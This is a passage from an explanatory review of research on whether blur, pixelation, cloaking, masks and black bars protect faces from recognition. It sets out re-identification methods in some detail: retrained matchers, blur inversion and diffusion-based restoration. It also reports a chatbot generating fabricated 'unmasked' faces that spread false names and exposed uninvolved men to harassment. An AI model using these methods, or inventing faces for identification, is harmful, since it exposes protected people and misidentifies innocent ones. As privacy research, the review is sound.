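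$$L_{\text{identity}} = 1 - \frac{c_{00} + c_{01} + c_{10} + c_{11}}{4}$$

They gave this loss a weight of 0.8. The other 0.2 went to a term that kept the student's embeddings of clear photographs close to the teacher's, so that the same network could process the gallery.

In principle $P$ can be any filter, including a blur, and a short calculation shows what would limit the attack. Suppose that many different faces would all produce the obscured picture $y$. The student can give only one embedding for $y$, whichever face it came from. If $m(y)$ is the average of the clear embeddings of all those faces, weighted by how likely each one is, the expected similarity is

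$$s(y)\cdot m(y)$$

with $s(y)$ normalised to length one. The best the student can do is point in the direction of $m(y)$, and the similarity it then reaches equals the length of $m(y)$. If only one person fits, and their embedding hardly varies, that length is close to 1. If ten people fit equally well and their embeddings stand at right angles to one another, it is $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32.

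A score of 0.32 might fall below a threshold, but the student's embedding would score about 0.32 with each of the ten and close to zero with everyone else, so the search would still reduce a large gallery to ten names. A filter can prevent a confident match and still leave a list short enough to check by hand.

### What FaceLinkGen achieved

Guo and colleagues tested this kind of search on portraits meant to be recognisable to friends but not to software. TIP-IM and Protego are cloaking methods, which make small changes to the pixels to mislead matchers. PerceptFace generates a face that software identifies as a different person but people still recognise as the same one. WDP alters the portrait with a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

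The training set held 2,048 images of 1,024 people, none of whom appeared in the test. The test used 192 queries, each with one matching picture in a gallery of 107,676 images. Only one image in each matching pair, chosen at random, was obscured, so some queries were clear photographs whose match in the gallery was obscured.

| Protection | Right picture first, before training | Right picture first, after training | In first five, after training |
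|---|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM | 3.1% | 89.6% | 95.8% |
| Protego | 2.6% | 88.0% | 93.2% |
| PerceptFace | 3.6% | 82.3% | 91.1% |
| WDP | 0.5% | 48.4% | 70.3% |

These rates do not apply to blurred or pixelated faces. Cloaking and similar methods must keep a face recognisable to people, so they leave most of its detail intact, and the student only has to learn to use that detail correctly. A strong blur removes detail that no training can bring back. The method still carries over, as does the evidence that it works on strangers in a large gallery after training on a small collection.

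The experiment also tested the effect of obscuring the gallery, this time with modern tools. When both pictures of a pair had gone through PerceptFace, ArcFace ranked the right one first 91.7% of the time without further training. PerceptFace changes each person's face consistently, so the two altered pictures still resembled each other. Part of the gain came from the test's design. The protected pictures formed a separate cluster, so ArcFace was in effect searching 192 pictures rather than 107,676. An observer who obscured the whole gallery would lose that advantage. With Protego, whose pictures did not cluster, protecting both sides brought no gain, and the rate stayed at 2.6% until Guo and colleagues trained the student.

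### Whether lists of celebrities flatter the attack

The best-known results for blur and pixelation come from tests on 530 celebrities, and there are good reasons to doubt that they apply to other people. A classifier with a fixed list always picks someone on it, so these tests cannot show how often it would misidentify a person who isn't listed. The training sets were also large, with more than 100 photographs per person. McPherson and colleagues split the photographs at random, so pictures from the same event could appear in both the training and test sets, and the network might partly have matched lighting, make-up or a hairstyle.

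Mahloujifar and colleagues raise a related objection to earlier attacks on obscured letters and digits. They consider those attacks small in scale, with only a handful of possible answers and quite fine pixelation. The face studies had more possible answers, and some of Hao and colleagues' mosaics were very coarse, but a gallery of 530 people is still small.

Hanisch and colleagues defend testing with short, closed lists. A large gallery makes a recognition test harder and a good result more impressive, but it makes an anonymisation test easier to pass, because the hidden face has more lookalikes to be confused with. They add that biometric data usually comes with other information that narrows the candidates. A defendant's friends who are looking for one witness among 30 workers have such a list. There may be no such list for a bystander in a street scene, so the objection to short lists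 still applies there.

In the same study, Hanisch and colleagues addressed the objection that the networks had already been trained on photographs of the people in the test. They retrained ArcFace on obscured photographs of 9,000 people from CelebA, another collection of celebrity pictures, and tested it on 1,000 others. Each of those 1,000 had 8 to 20 photographs. The researchers used three-quarters of these to train the system to recognise that person when obscured, so it had 6 to 15 examples of each candidate instead of more than 100.

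Their blur had a kernel size of 101 on face crops 224 pixels wide. If the software used the usual rule for sigma, sigma was 0.069 of the picture's width, making the blur stronger than in Hao and colleagues' test. It would leave about 22% of the contrast at 4 cycles per face width and 0.2% at 8. The retrained ArcFace still identified more than 60% of the blurred faces, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing.

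The other systems in the comparison, including the ordinary ArcFace, stayed below 30% on the same blurred faces. They too had learned the 1,000 candidates from blurred photographs, but nobody had retrained their underlying networks. Retraining the network at least doubled the rate, so the simpler method of adding a classifier to an ordinary matcher may badly underestimate how much identifying information remains in a blurred face.

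Averaging faces again protected best against matching. With a version of k-Same that mixed each face with faces from a separate collection, the retrained ArcFace stayed below 30%, hardly better than the ordinary ArcFace. The formal limit did not apply to this version of k-Same either.

In another experiment, Hao and colleagues trained a network called Pix2Pix to turn obscured faces back into clear ones, using some of the 530 people for training and others for testing. An ordinary ResNet50 then tried to identify the restored faces. For the blur with a kernel size of 35, it identified 36.7%, compared with 0.9% without restoration. Pix2Pix had never trained on those people, so it had learned something about the blur that applied to new faces. Restoration helped much less with coarse mosaics, raising the rate from 0.2% to 0.6% for 35-pixel blocks and from 0.3% to 4.3% for 15-pixel blocks. For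 faces averaged with k-Same, it lowered the rate from 1.2% to 0.5%.

The largest gap in this evidence is that neither result shows how often a blurred stranger would be identified in a gallery of millions. Hanisch and colleagues tested blurred strangers against a list of 1,000, while Guo and colleagues used unblurred faces to search more than 100,000 images.

For a short list, the figures do allow an estimate. Suppose a retrained matcher identifies 60% of faces among 1,000 people, and an observer has 30 candidates. If every portrait were equally hard, the rank-1 formula would give

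$$0.60^{29/999} \approx 0.985$$

Variation between portraits lowers the rate, but a shorter list of similar people cannot make the right person harder to find. The rate for 30 candidates should therefore be between 60% and 98.5%.

Re-identification in a large gallery depends on how many people remain distinctive after the filter, and that share may be substantial. When Hanisch and colleagues kept only the people who were easiest to tell apart, accuracy on blurred faces started near 80% instead of 60%. Average accuracy, whether for celebrities or any other group, can understate the risk to a person with an unusual face.

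## Third test: restoring the face before matching

An observer can try to restore the obscured portrait, producing a clear-looking face by calculation or with a generative model, instead of adapting the matcher to the filter. An ordinary matcher then compares the restored face with a gallery of clear photographs. Restoration cannot add information about the person, but it can turn faint or scrambled traces into details that a matcher trained on clear faces can use.

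An observer can restore a face by inversion or by generation. Inversion solves for the picture that the filter would turn into the published one, and it recovers only what survived the filter. Generation produces a plausible face consistent with the published picture, guessing the missing details from what a model has learned about other faces. Many tools combine the two.

Restoration was a known threat a decade ago. Ruchaud and Dugelay (2016) showed in *Automatic face anonymization in visual data* that existing methods can partly cancel a filter's effect on face recognition once the filter's type and strength are known.

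### Filters that only move pixels

Inversion works best on filters that rearrange a picture without averaging it. In *AI Can Rebuild Blurred Faces, So How Do We Protect People Now?* (anlen and Ivens, 2026), the digital forensics expert Hany Farid describes such a case from nearly 20 years ago. A serious criminal had posted photographs online with their face twisted into a spiral. Running the same photo-editing tool in reverse untwisted the face, which led to the person being identified and arrested.

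A swirl turns each pixel around a central point by an angle that depends on its distance from that point. Turning each pixel back by its own angle restores the image, apart from small rounding losses. A swirl doesn't average pixels as a Gaussian blur does, although anlen and Ivens call the effect a "spiral blur", so the case is weak evidence that an observer could undo a real blur.

In another rearrangement, Todt and colleagues cut each face into blocks 32 pixels wide and shuffled them in the same order every time. A simple program learned the order by matching pixel colours between clear and shuffled training pictures. After it had put the blocks back, matchers identified the faces as well as they did in clear photographs.

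### Inverting a blur

Mahloujifar and colleagues developed an inversion attack for blurs produced by ordinary image software. Let $y$ be the published picture and $G$ the filter. The attack searches for the picture $x^*$ that the filter would turn into something as close as possible to $y$:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \lVert y - G(x) \rVert$$

The program starts with random noise, applies the filter to it and measures how much the result differs from the published picture. It then calculates how changing each pixel would affect that difference, adjusts all the pixels slightly and repeats the process thousands of times, none of which requires information about faces.

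The hard part is copying the filter exactly. Real software pads the edges of the picture, replaces the Gaussian with faster approximations and rounds the values. Rounding is a particular obstacle because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, which gives the program no indication of which way to adjust the pixel. Mahloujifar and colleagues rebuilt each operation and had the program ignore rounding when calculating the adjustments. They also assumed that the observer knows the filter's settings and exactly which part of the picture it covered.

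A picture of two pixels, with brightness 100 and 200, shows why this can work for a blur but not for a mosaic. If a blur gives each pixel 70% of its own value and 30% of its neighbour's, the result is 130 and 170, and anyone who knows the weights can solve two equations to recover 100 and 200. A mosaic with a single block replaces both values with their average, 150. Pixels of 200 and 100, or 50 and 250, would also average 150, so no calculation can determine which picture was the original.

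A very strong blur also loses information in practice. With weights of 50.1% and 49.9%, the blurred values are 149.9 and 150.1, which still determine the original, but an image file rounds both to 150. On a real face, inversion has to amplify the contrast that the blur weakened, which also amplifies the rounding errors. For a sigma of 12.5 pixels on a face 256 pixels wide, it must multiply the contrast of patterns at 8 cycles per face width by about 20, and of patterns at 16 cycles by about 170,000. The amplified errors would hide the finer patterns. Inversion can therefore sharpen a blurred face considerably without recovering the original photograph.

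### What the proofs establish

Mahloujifar and colleagues also analysed how much each filter can hide in principle. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that a photograph of one person looks like picture $x$, and $Q(x)$ the same for another person. A standard measure of how easily an observer can tell the two people apart is the Rényi divergence, which for a finite set of possible pictures is

$$D_\alpha(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\log \sum_x P(x)^{\alpha}\,Q(x)^{1-\alpha}$$

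The measure is zero if both people produce the same pictures equally often, and it grows as their pictures become more distinct. The number $\alpha$, here greater than 1, controls how heavily the measure weights pictures that are much more typical of the first person.

A full-precision blur never gives two different pictures the same result, so the sum has the same terms as before. The divergence therefore does not change, which means that the blur provides no protection by this measure.

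A mosaic combines the terms of all the pictures that share the same block averages, so the divergence can fall or stay the same but cannot rise. It stays the same in the extreme case where one person's pictures are always black and the other's always white. Replacing the whole face with one fixed colour makes all pictures identical and reduces the divergence to zero.

No general guarantee for mosaics follows, because the amount of protection depends on the people and their photographs. Mahloujifar and colleagues do prove a limit for DP-Pix, which adds random noise to each block of a mosaic and then blurs the result. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and $W$ is the distance between the two people's distributions of pictures, the divergence is at most

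$$\frac{\alpha W^2}{\sigma^2}$$

This limit may be too high to be useful, because two people could be easy to tell apart and still satisfy it. In the tests, $\sigma$ was 0.04, or about 10 of 255 brightness levels if the scale ran from 0 to 1. If two people's 4 by 4 mosaics differ by 0.1 in each of their 48 colour values, $W^2$ is 0.48 even when $W$ is measured on the mosaics alone, and with $\alpha = 2$ the limit is 600.

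### Inversion results

Mahloujifar and colleagues showed examples of blurred and inverted faces from a research dataset, but took their measurements on licence plates, house numbers and handwritten digits. For ethical reasons, they did not measure whether inversion makes real people recognisable.

The researchers first tested how well software trained on clear pictures could read the obscured ones before and after inversion. In a separate classification attack, they trained a new classifier on labelled obscured pictures, which corresponds to the retrained matcher in the second test. They had too few labelled characters to do this for licence plates.

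| Pictures | Treatment | Read correctly before inversion | After inversion | By a classifier trained on obscured pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence plates | Smaller blur | 35% | 88% | Not tested |
| Licence plates | Larger blur | 26% | 60% | Not tested |
| Licence plates | 4 by 4 mosaic | 24.6% | 24.6% | Not tested |
| House numbers | Smaller blur | 56.8% | 84.2% | 84% |
| House numbers | Larger blur | 29.6% | 55.4% | 72% |
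| House numbers | 4 by 4 mosaic | 25.9% | 25.9% | 55.1% |
| Handwritten digits | Smaller blur | 47.8% | 79.8% | 97.6% |
| Handwritten digits | Larger blur | 12.9% | 58.8% | 95.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 4 by 4 mosaic | 23.5% | 23.4% | 83.5% |

The licence plate figures are percentages of characters read correctly, not whole plates. If errors were independent, the software would read a whole seven-character plate correctly only 3% of the time at 60% accuracy, and 41% of the time at 88%. The plate reader also got 22% of characters right when each plate was a single flat colour, perhaps because it had learned the fixed structure of European plates. Its 26% on plates with the larger blur was therefore only slightly better than its score with no visible characters, which makes the rise to 60% more striking.

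The licence plate results don't compare blur and mosaic fairly, because the mosaic had removed much more detail before the inversion began. By the contrast formula, the larger blur left about half the contrast at 7 or 8 cycles along the plate's diagonal, while a 4 by 4 mosaic can show no more than 2 cycles from side to side. The square digit pictures allow a better comparison, because the larger blur had a sigma of about a fifth of the picture's width and left only about 4% of the contrast at 2 cycles. Inversion still raised accuracy on the blurred handwritten digits by 46 percentage points, but it did not improve accuracy on the mosaics.

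Mosaics are less safe than this suggests. In the classification attack, a classifier trained on the same 4 by 4 mosaics read 83.5% of the handwritten digits correctly. The 16 blocks contained enough information to tell most digits apart, although no calculation could recover the original strokes. With only one block per mosaic, the classifier still read 22% of the handwritten digits correctly, probably because some digits use more ink than others.

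Mahloujifar and colleagues consider the classification attack less realistic because an observer may not have obscured pictures labelled with the correct answers, but for faces such pictures are easy to make. The percentages for digits should not be applied to faces, because there are only ten digits and they differ in a few thick strokes, while two faces may differ only in fine details.

### Training a network to restore faces

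When many faces would produce the same obscured picture, restoring a face from it requires some knowledge of what faces look like. Todt and colleagues call this reconstruction. For example, a network can learn that a person's eyes are at about the same height and are usually the same colour.

The researchers trained restoration networks for 15 ways of hiding a face, using photographs of 4,500 celebrities. Each network learned from pairs of obscured and clear pictures to turn the obscured version into the clear one. The researchers then restored obscured photographs of 300 other people and used ordinary matchers to compare the results with a gallery of clear photographs of the same 300. None of these people had appeared in the restoration training, so the networks could not have memorised their faces.

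Restoration at least partly reversed 11 of the 15 treatments, though to very different degrees. The network almost completely reversed a treatment that replaces half of the pixels with grey dots, but it barely improved identification after one that keeps a small sample of pixels and interpolates the rest. Across all 15 treatments, the matchers identified an average of 49.2% of restored faces.

The grey dots came with a kind of mathematical privacy guarantee that does not limit identification. It limits what an observer can learn from two pictures that differ in a single pixel, but two people's faces differ in thousands of pixels, and the remaining half of the pixels reveals much about the missing half.

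The four treatments that resisted restoration all replaced the original face. Two were versions of k-Same, which averages several people's faces, and the other two, DeepPrivacy and CIAGAN, generated new faces. For each of the four, the matchers identified at most 15% of the people after restoration.

An observer can train the network without photographs of real people. When Todt and colleagues trained it on computer-generated faces, it still worked well on real faces for most treatments. It worked less well when the filter used in training differed from the one on the portrait, and its performance fell further as the difference grew.

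The blur and mosaic in these tests were fairly weak. The blur had a kernel size of 29 on pictures 224 pixels wide, which gives a sigma of 0.021 of the picture's width by the usual conversion from kernel size. The mosaic had 16 blocks across. The results show that restoration works on a wide range of treatments, but not that it works on a strong blur.

### Restoring heavily blurred faces

Zhai and colleagues built a system called Revelio for stronger blurs. It uses a diffusion model, which learns to make pictures by removing noise. In training, software adds random noise to a clear photograph until the face disappears, and a network learns to predict the noise so that the software can subtract it. Revelio's network also receives the blurred version of the photograph, $x$. If $y_t$ is the noisy picture, $\gamma_t$ indicates how noisy it is and $\varepsilon$ is the noise, training minimises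 the average of

$$\lVert f(x, y_t, \gamma_t) - \varepsilon \rVert^2$$

where $f$ is the network's prediction. To restore a portrait, the software starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. The blurred picture steers each step towards faces that fit it.

The starting noise is random, so every run produces a somewhat different face. When the blur is heavy, some of these faces closely resemble the right person and others look quite different. Revelio therefore makes 50 faces from each portrait, finds the most similar clear photograph for each, and picks the name that comes up most often. It then retrains part of the model on that person's photographs and produces a final, more faithful picture.

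Zhai and colleagues trained the model on 28,000 photographs of 6,084 celebrities, which also served as the gallery. They tested it on 97 other photographs of 50 of those celebrities. They compared Revelio with a retrained ArcFace and with four older restoration methods, including PULSE, a tool that searches a face generator's output for a sharp face that matches a low-resolution picture.

| What the matcher received | Identified under light blur | Identified under heavy blur |
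|---|---|---|
| Blurred portrait without restoration | 38.1% | 0% |
| Blurred portrait, retrained matcher | 60.8% | 51.5% |
| Face restored by PULSE | 0% | 0% |
| Face restored by GFP-GAN | 26.8% | 1.0% |
| Face restored by DifFace | 37.1% | 1.0% |
| Face restored by the Fantômas network | 35.0% | 8.0% |
| Face restored by Revelio | 100% | 95.9% |

Under heavy blur, Revelio identified 93 of the 97 portraits. Allowing for chance in a sample of that size, the true rate is between roughly 90% and 98%, but the range should be wider because many portraits showed the same people. In the errors that Zhai and colleagues examined, the system had chosen someone with similar features or make-up.

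Revelio and the retrained matcher started from the same blurred portraits, so the portraits must have contained much more identifying information than the 51.5% in the second test suggested. The retrained matcher probably did worse partly because the reference set had only about five photographs per person, very few for training a classifier. A poor result from one retrained matcher is therefore not enough to show that a blur is safe.

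Hiding the strength of the blur would not have helped much. Zhai and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate the kernel size from the picture, with an average error of less than one pixel, and Revelio still worked with errors of up to six pixels. When the researchers blurred pictures without the usual relation between kernel size and sigma, the network estimated a kernel size with a similar visual effect, and a model trained for nearly that size still restored the face.

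The researchers also altered lightly blurred portraits before restoration. Rotation reduced identification only from 100% to 87.6%, but JPEG compression, added noise and a different kind of blur each reduced it to zero. They then trained the model further on compressed portraits, which raised identification from zero to 88.7%. They did not repeat this for noise or the other blur, so it is unclear how well those would protect against an observer who had trained a model to handle them.

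### People the model had never seen

The main limitation of Revelio's 95.9% result is that the model had trained on other photographs of everyone it identified. Zhai and colleagues did this deliberately, because diffusion models partly memorise their training pictures and can therefore reproduce the features of people they have seen. They also divided the photographs at random, so pictures from the same event may have appeared in both training and testing, as in McPherson and colleagues' study.

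This requirement protects a bystander more than a witness. Nobody is likely to train a model on every person who might have been in a shopping street. But the defendant's friends in the warehouse example have only 30 candidates, and they could add photographs of all 30 to the training set.

Zhai and colleagues also tested 97 heavily blurred photographs of 91 people who were in neither the training photographs nor the gallery. Correct identification was therefore impossible, so they measured how closely each restored face resembled its original, using the distance between the two faces' ArcFace embeddings. A distance of 0 would mean a perfect match.

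For people in the training set, the average distance was 0.71 before the final retraining step. For unseen people, it was 0.86 when the system correctly classified them as missing from the gallery and 0.78 when it did not. Heavily blurred portraits without restoration averaged 1.50, but for the people in the main test. If these distances are angles in radians, as the values suggest, 0.86 is about 49 degrees and 1.50 is about 86 degrees, which is close to what unrelated faces would produce.

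Some of what the model had learned about reversing the blur therefore applied to new faces. But the test compared each restored face with the original, unblurred photograph, which had the same pose and light. Matching it to a different photograph of the same person would be harder, and Zhai and colleagues did not try that with people the model had not trained on. The best evidence that such matching can work is still an older experiment by Hao and colleagues. At a similar strength of blur, an ordinary matcher identified more than a third of the restored faces that the restoration network had not trained on.

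A restored face can also identify someone without a gallery. If an observer posts it online, a relative or colleague may recognise the person. Zhai and colleagues mention this risk but did not test it with human viewers.

### Why a convincing face can be the wrong person's

In the earlier example, ten people's faces fit an obscured portrait equally well. A generator that has learned these odds perfectly will show the right face one time in ten. The wrong faces will look just as sharp, because sharpness depends on how well the generator draws faces in general, not on how much information about this person survives in the portrait.

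To evaluate restoration methods, Zhai and colleagues measured realism with a standard score that compares a set of restored pictures with a set of real ones. The table covers the heavy blur, and lower numbers are better in both columns.

| Method | Difference from real photographs | Distance from the right person's embedding |
|---|---|---|
| No restoration | 291 | 1.50 |
| DifFace | 100 | 1.26 |
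| PULSE | 117 | 1.42 |
| GFP-GAN | 124 | 1.28 |
| Fantômas network | 135 | 1.16 |
| Revelio | 40 | 0.64 |

Among the four older methods, the Fantômas network produced the least realistic pictures but came closest to the right person. PULSE made the portraits look far more like photographs but hardly brought them closer to the people they showed. Under light blur, the matcher did worse with all four methods than with no restoration. PULSE reduced the identification rate from 38.1% to zero, so the details it invented must have hidden clues that the matcher had been using.

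Todt and colleagues found the same problem with treatments that remove large parts of a face, including bars over the eyes. For several of these, matchers adapted to the obscured pictures did better than ordinary matchers given restored ones, and even ordinary matchers given unrestored pictures did nearly as well. The researchers concluded that face recognition works better with missing information than with wrongly reconstructed information.

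Revelio's final step can make a mistake look more convincing. If the system has picked the wrong person, it retrains the model on that person's photographs, which would tend to make the final portrait look more like them. A viewer who compares the portrait with the photographs will see a resemblance that the software helped to create, so the resemblance is not independent evidence of a match.

Wrong names are especially likely when the right person may be missing from the gallery. Revelio rejects a portrait if none of its 50 restored faces is close enough to a gallery photograph. At the threshold Zhai and colleagues report, it correctly rejected 92% of portraits of absent people and would have given the other 8% somebody else's name. It also wrongly rejected 12% of portraits of people who were in the gallery.

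Suppose an observer searches for 1,000 blurred people, of whom 100 are in the gallery. For those 100, the system would give about 84 right names and 4 wrong ones, which matches the headline accuracy of 95.9% for accepted portraits of people in the gallery. It would also give 72 wrong names for the 900 people who are absent, so nearly half of its 160 names would be wrong.

### "Unmasked" faces in the news

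In the cases news organisations have documented, people mostly used general-purpose chatbots and image generators. Nobody had trained these tools on the filter in question or given them a gallery containing the right person. In several cases the face was partly or wholly covered, so the picture held no information from which to restore the hidden part.

In September 2025, after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, the FBI released grainy pictures of a man in a cap and sunglasses. Social media users asked the chatbot on X to enhance them. According to CBS News, one result showed a man who appeared much older than the 22-year-old later arrested. PolitiFact found another in which the man looked like the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

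A sheriff's office in Utah shared one of these pictures as a "much clearer image of the suspect" and later added a note that it appeared to be AI-enhanced. DW's *Fact check* (2025) compared it with the original and found unnaturally smooth skin, as well as a watch and a person in the background that were not in the original. After the arrest, users compared the generated face with the suspect's mugshot and took differences in the ears and mouth as evidence that the police had caught the wrong man, although the identification was correct.

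In January 2026, a masked immigration agent shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis. Within hours, users were asking the chatbot to remove the agent's mask. McCarthy and Chopra (2026), in *After Minneapolis shooting, AI fabrications of victim and shooter*, found dozens of posts sharing the results, one with more than 1.3 million views.

NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that a generated face also circulated with a name that was not the agent's. Angry users turned on at least two men with that name, a gun shop owner in Missouri and a newspaper publisher in Minnesota, neither of whom had any connection with the shooting. It is unclear where the false name came from, and it may not have come from the generated face. Farid told NPR that AI enhancement tends to "hallucinate facial details", so an enhanced picture may be clear but useless for identifying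 anyone.

anlen and Ivens present the Minneapolis case as a sign that AI can turn an unidentifiable picture into an identifiable one, because somebody could compare the generated face with a database. But the mask covered part of the face completely, and a search with the generated picture would partly be a search for invented features. The case is much better evidence of the danger to uninvolved people than of the danger to the person behind the mask.

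Weeks later, the US Justice Department released millions of pages about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, with the faces of alleged victims obscured. DW's *Fact check* (2026) found a post with more than 17.6 million views in which a user asked the chatbot to unblur a girl's face. CP24's *AI tool on X creating fake images related to Epstein files* (2026) reports that the investigative group Bellingcat examined 31 such requests made between 30 January and 5 February, and that 27 produced fake images. Black boxes covered many of the faces, so the originals could not be restored, but someone who happens to resemble a generated face could still be mistaken for the person in the photograph.

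Restoring a blurred face can reveal accurate information about a person even when the restored face is wrong. anlen and Ivens, who work for the human rights organisations WITNESS and Human Rights Watch, ran a published photograph of two children with blurred faces through commercial sharpening tools. The tools produced plausible faces that may not have been the children's own but suggested age, gender and ethnicity. These clues may help an observer shorten a list of candidates.

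## Black bars, masks and what lies outside the covered area

A solid patch leaves nothing to restore. Let $x$ be the brightness of a pixel in the original photograph, and let $m$ be 1 under the patch and 0 elsewhere. A black patch gives the published pixel the brightness

$$y = (1-m)\,x$$

Under the patch, $y$ is 0 whatever $x$ was. Mahloujifar and colleagues compared a black patch with a blur, a mosaic and a mosaic with added noise, and only the patch resisted both inversion and classifiers trained on obscured pictures. Outside the patch, $y$ equals $x$, so the rest of the picture is unchanged. A patch therefore protects someone only to the extent that what remains visible of the face and its surroundings doesn't identify them.

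### A bar over the eyes

Doctors have put black bars over patients' eyes in photographs since the mid-20th century. *How much of a face is a face* (Cho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the practice persists, and some journals have accepted a bar in place of the patient's consent.

Preston, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Informed Consent In Facial Photograph Publishing*, tested black bars on human viewers. They took portraits of 20 celebrities, blackened the backgrounds and covered each face with a black box that shrank in steps. They did the reverse for 20 other celebrities, starting with two small windows over the eyes and widening the view. Sixteen university students and staff watched each face emerge and said as soon as they recognised it. The researchers excluded faces a viewer did not recognise even when fully uncovered.

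| Part of the face | Recognised with this part covered | Recognised with only this part showing |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes and eyebrows | 95.5% | 52.4% |
| Eyes, eyebrows and forehead | 94.8% | 70.7% |
| Eyes, eyebrows, forehead and nose | 84.8% | 92.5% |

Each figure includes faces that viewers had already recognised at an earlier step, when less of the face was visible. In the first row, viewers recognised nearly everyone when a traditional bar hid the eyes and eyebrows, but only about half when the eyes and eyebrows were all they could see, so the bar covers the less revealing part of the portrait.

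Showing less of the face made people harder to recognise. When the eyebrows were hidden, viewers recognised 31.6% of faces from the strip and only 2% from the two small windows. Sixteen new viewers, shown strips of one side of the face, recognised 40.9% from an eye, its eyebrow and half the forehead.

These numbers probably overstate how easily a stranger would recognise a patient, because the viewers knew that every face belonged to a celebrity and could guess repeatedly. Preston and colleagues defend the first condition by arguing that a patient's friends and relatives also start with a short list, since they know who has the disease shown in the photograph. In focus groups reported in *Publishing Identifiable Patient Photographs in the Digital Age*, patients, doctors and medical students mostly thought the bar gave limited protection, although some said they would feel less exposed with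 one.

Software can also match faces whose eyes have been removed. Cho and colleagues replaced parts of computer-generated faces with random noise and had an image generator fill the gaps. An open-source matcher then compared each result with the original picture. It accepted 98.87% of the 8,702 faces as matches when the eyes had been replaced, and between 97.98% and 99.93% when any single feature had been replaced. The rate fell to between 47% and 71% with three features replaced, and to 33.93% with the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth all replaced.

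The generator had no direct information about the area replaced by noise, so most of the evidence for a match must have come from the untouched part of the face. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the test was easier than a real search because that part came from the same photograph used for comparison. They add that synthetic faces may be easier to reconstruct than real ones.

Pararajasingham (2026), in *Regional Complementarity and Learned Weighting for Occluded Face Verification*, tested an ordinary matcher, SFace, on real photographs taken on different occasions, comparing pictures of 24 people in sunglasses with uncovered pictures. The AUC (the chance that a true pair outscores a pair of strangers) was 0.944, compared with 0.999 when neither face was covered. Without the usual alignment step, the sunglasses AUC dropped to 0.778. Much of the accuracy lost to a bar over the eyes can therefore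 come from disrupted alignment, which an observer can correct by hand.

### A covering over the nose and mouth

Because of the pandemic, face masks have been tested more thoroughly than any other face covering. In July 2020, NIST reported that even the best of 89 pre-pandemic algorithms had error rates of 5% to 50% when comparing masked and unmasked pictures of the same person.

Developers adapted their algorithms to masks within months. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, tested 152 algorithms on 6.2 million photographs. They digitally drew masks on pictures of travellers at the US border and compared these pictures with unmasked photographs from applications for visas and other immigration benefits. At a threshold that allowed one false match in 100,000, the best algorithms missed about 0.3% of true pairs without masks and about 5%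 with the largest mask, which covered around 70% of the face. Some others that did well on uncovered faces missed 10% to 40% of true pairs with masks.

Miss rates rose with the height of the mask. For the median recent algorithm, a mask worn below the nose multiplied the miss rate by about 6, one covering the nose in the usual way by 20, and one reaching almost to the eyes by 30. Many algorithms also made more errors with black and red masks than with white and light-blue ones, but Ngan and colleagues could not explain why.

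By December 2023 the best miss rate for masked faces had fallen to 0.60%, against 0.13% for uncovered ones, at a threshold ten times as strict. These figures come from *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, a summary of NIST's results by Neurotechnology, whose own algorithm came third. The summary covers five mask designs, so 0.60% may not apply to the largest. Even so, the best error rate on masked faces was by then about the same as the best rate on uncovered faces three years earlier.

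In *Masked Face Recognition under Different Backbones*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained several networks for airport security, adding masks to 15% of the training faces. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, one large network matched 80.93% of masked same-person pairs without this training and 90.07% with it. Searching a gallery is harder than these one-to-one comparisons, and the table shows how the mask-trained version did in searches.

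| People in the gallery | Uncovered face, right person first | Masked face, right person first | Masked face, right person in first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 98.15% | 89.60% | 96.55% |
| 30,000 | 97.32% | 85.33% | 94.06% |
| 100,000 | 96.05% | 80.22% | 90.30% |

Making the gallery ten times larger lowered accuracy by about two percentage points for uncovered faces and more than nine for masked ones. A mask is some help to someone hiding from a search of the whole web, but very little to someone on a list of 30 colleagues. Zhang and colleagues drew both training and test pictures from the same web collection and had not yet tried the networks on airport photographs, where results may be worse.

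Ngan and colleagues found that most algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches at the same threshold when both faces were masked, presumably because masks make strangers look more alike. An observer can avoid this problem by comparing the masked face with unmasked photographs.

NIST used digital masks that had uniform colours and fitted well. On real masks, Pararajasingham's results with SFace varied widely between datasets. The AUC was 0.997 on a set of 802 pairs and 0.819 on a set of 21,798 pairs, but in the larger set the names were unverified and SFace's detector or alignment failed for 1,155 pairs. A third set, with only nine masked people, gave an AUC of 0.940.

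### The eye region alone

NIST's mask tests are also the best evidence of how much the eyes, eyebrows and forehead reveal, because its largest mask left little else visible. The best algorithms of 2020 recognised about 95% of people from that region.

Pararajasingham measured the region's contribution more directly by adapting two versions of a general-purpose image network to faces. One received the whole face, and the other only a crop with the eyes, eyebrows and top of the nose. Both were trained on pictures of 128 people, none of whom appeared in the test. The table gives the AUC.

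| Input to the network | No covering | Mask | Sunglasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole face | 0.941 | 0.885 | 0.891 |
| Eye region | 0.888 | 0.922 | 0.791 |

When a face was masked, the network did better if it ignored the covered half. The sample of nine masked people was very small, but the advantage held in eight of nine repetitions that each left out one person, which is some reassurance. An observer can see the mask in the portrait and choose to ignore the covered half, so a test of a mask should include a matcher specialised for the eyes.

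A network can have a high AUC and still perform poorly at a strict threshold. When Pararajasingham allowed one false match in 100, the eye-region network accepted only 8.5% of the masked true pairs, while an equal mixture of both versions accepted 29%. Such a network could shorten a list of suspects but would be nearly useless for a large search. The comparison with NIST's figures suggests that the main weakness was the small training set of 128 people, since a network can learn far more about eyes from millions of faces.

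### A patch over the inner face

A larger patch can cover the forehead, eyes, nose, cheeks and mouth together. Preston and colleagues began their black-box series with this covering, which left only the hair and neck visible. Viewers still recognised 55.5% of the celebrities, and because the background was black, they had no scenery to help them.

A patient's sister knows the patient's hair, hairline and neck at least as well as a student knows an actor's, even though celebrities' hairstyles are unusually well known. The result also fits the earlier finding that coarse pixelation hid people much better when it covered the hair as well as the face.

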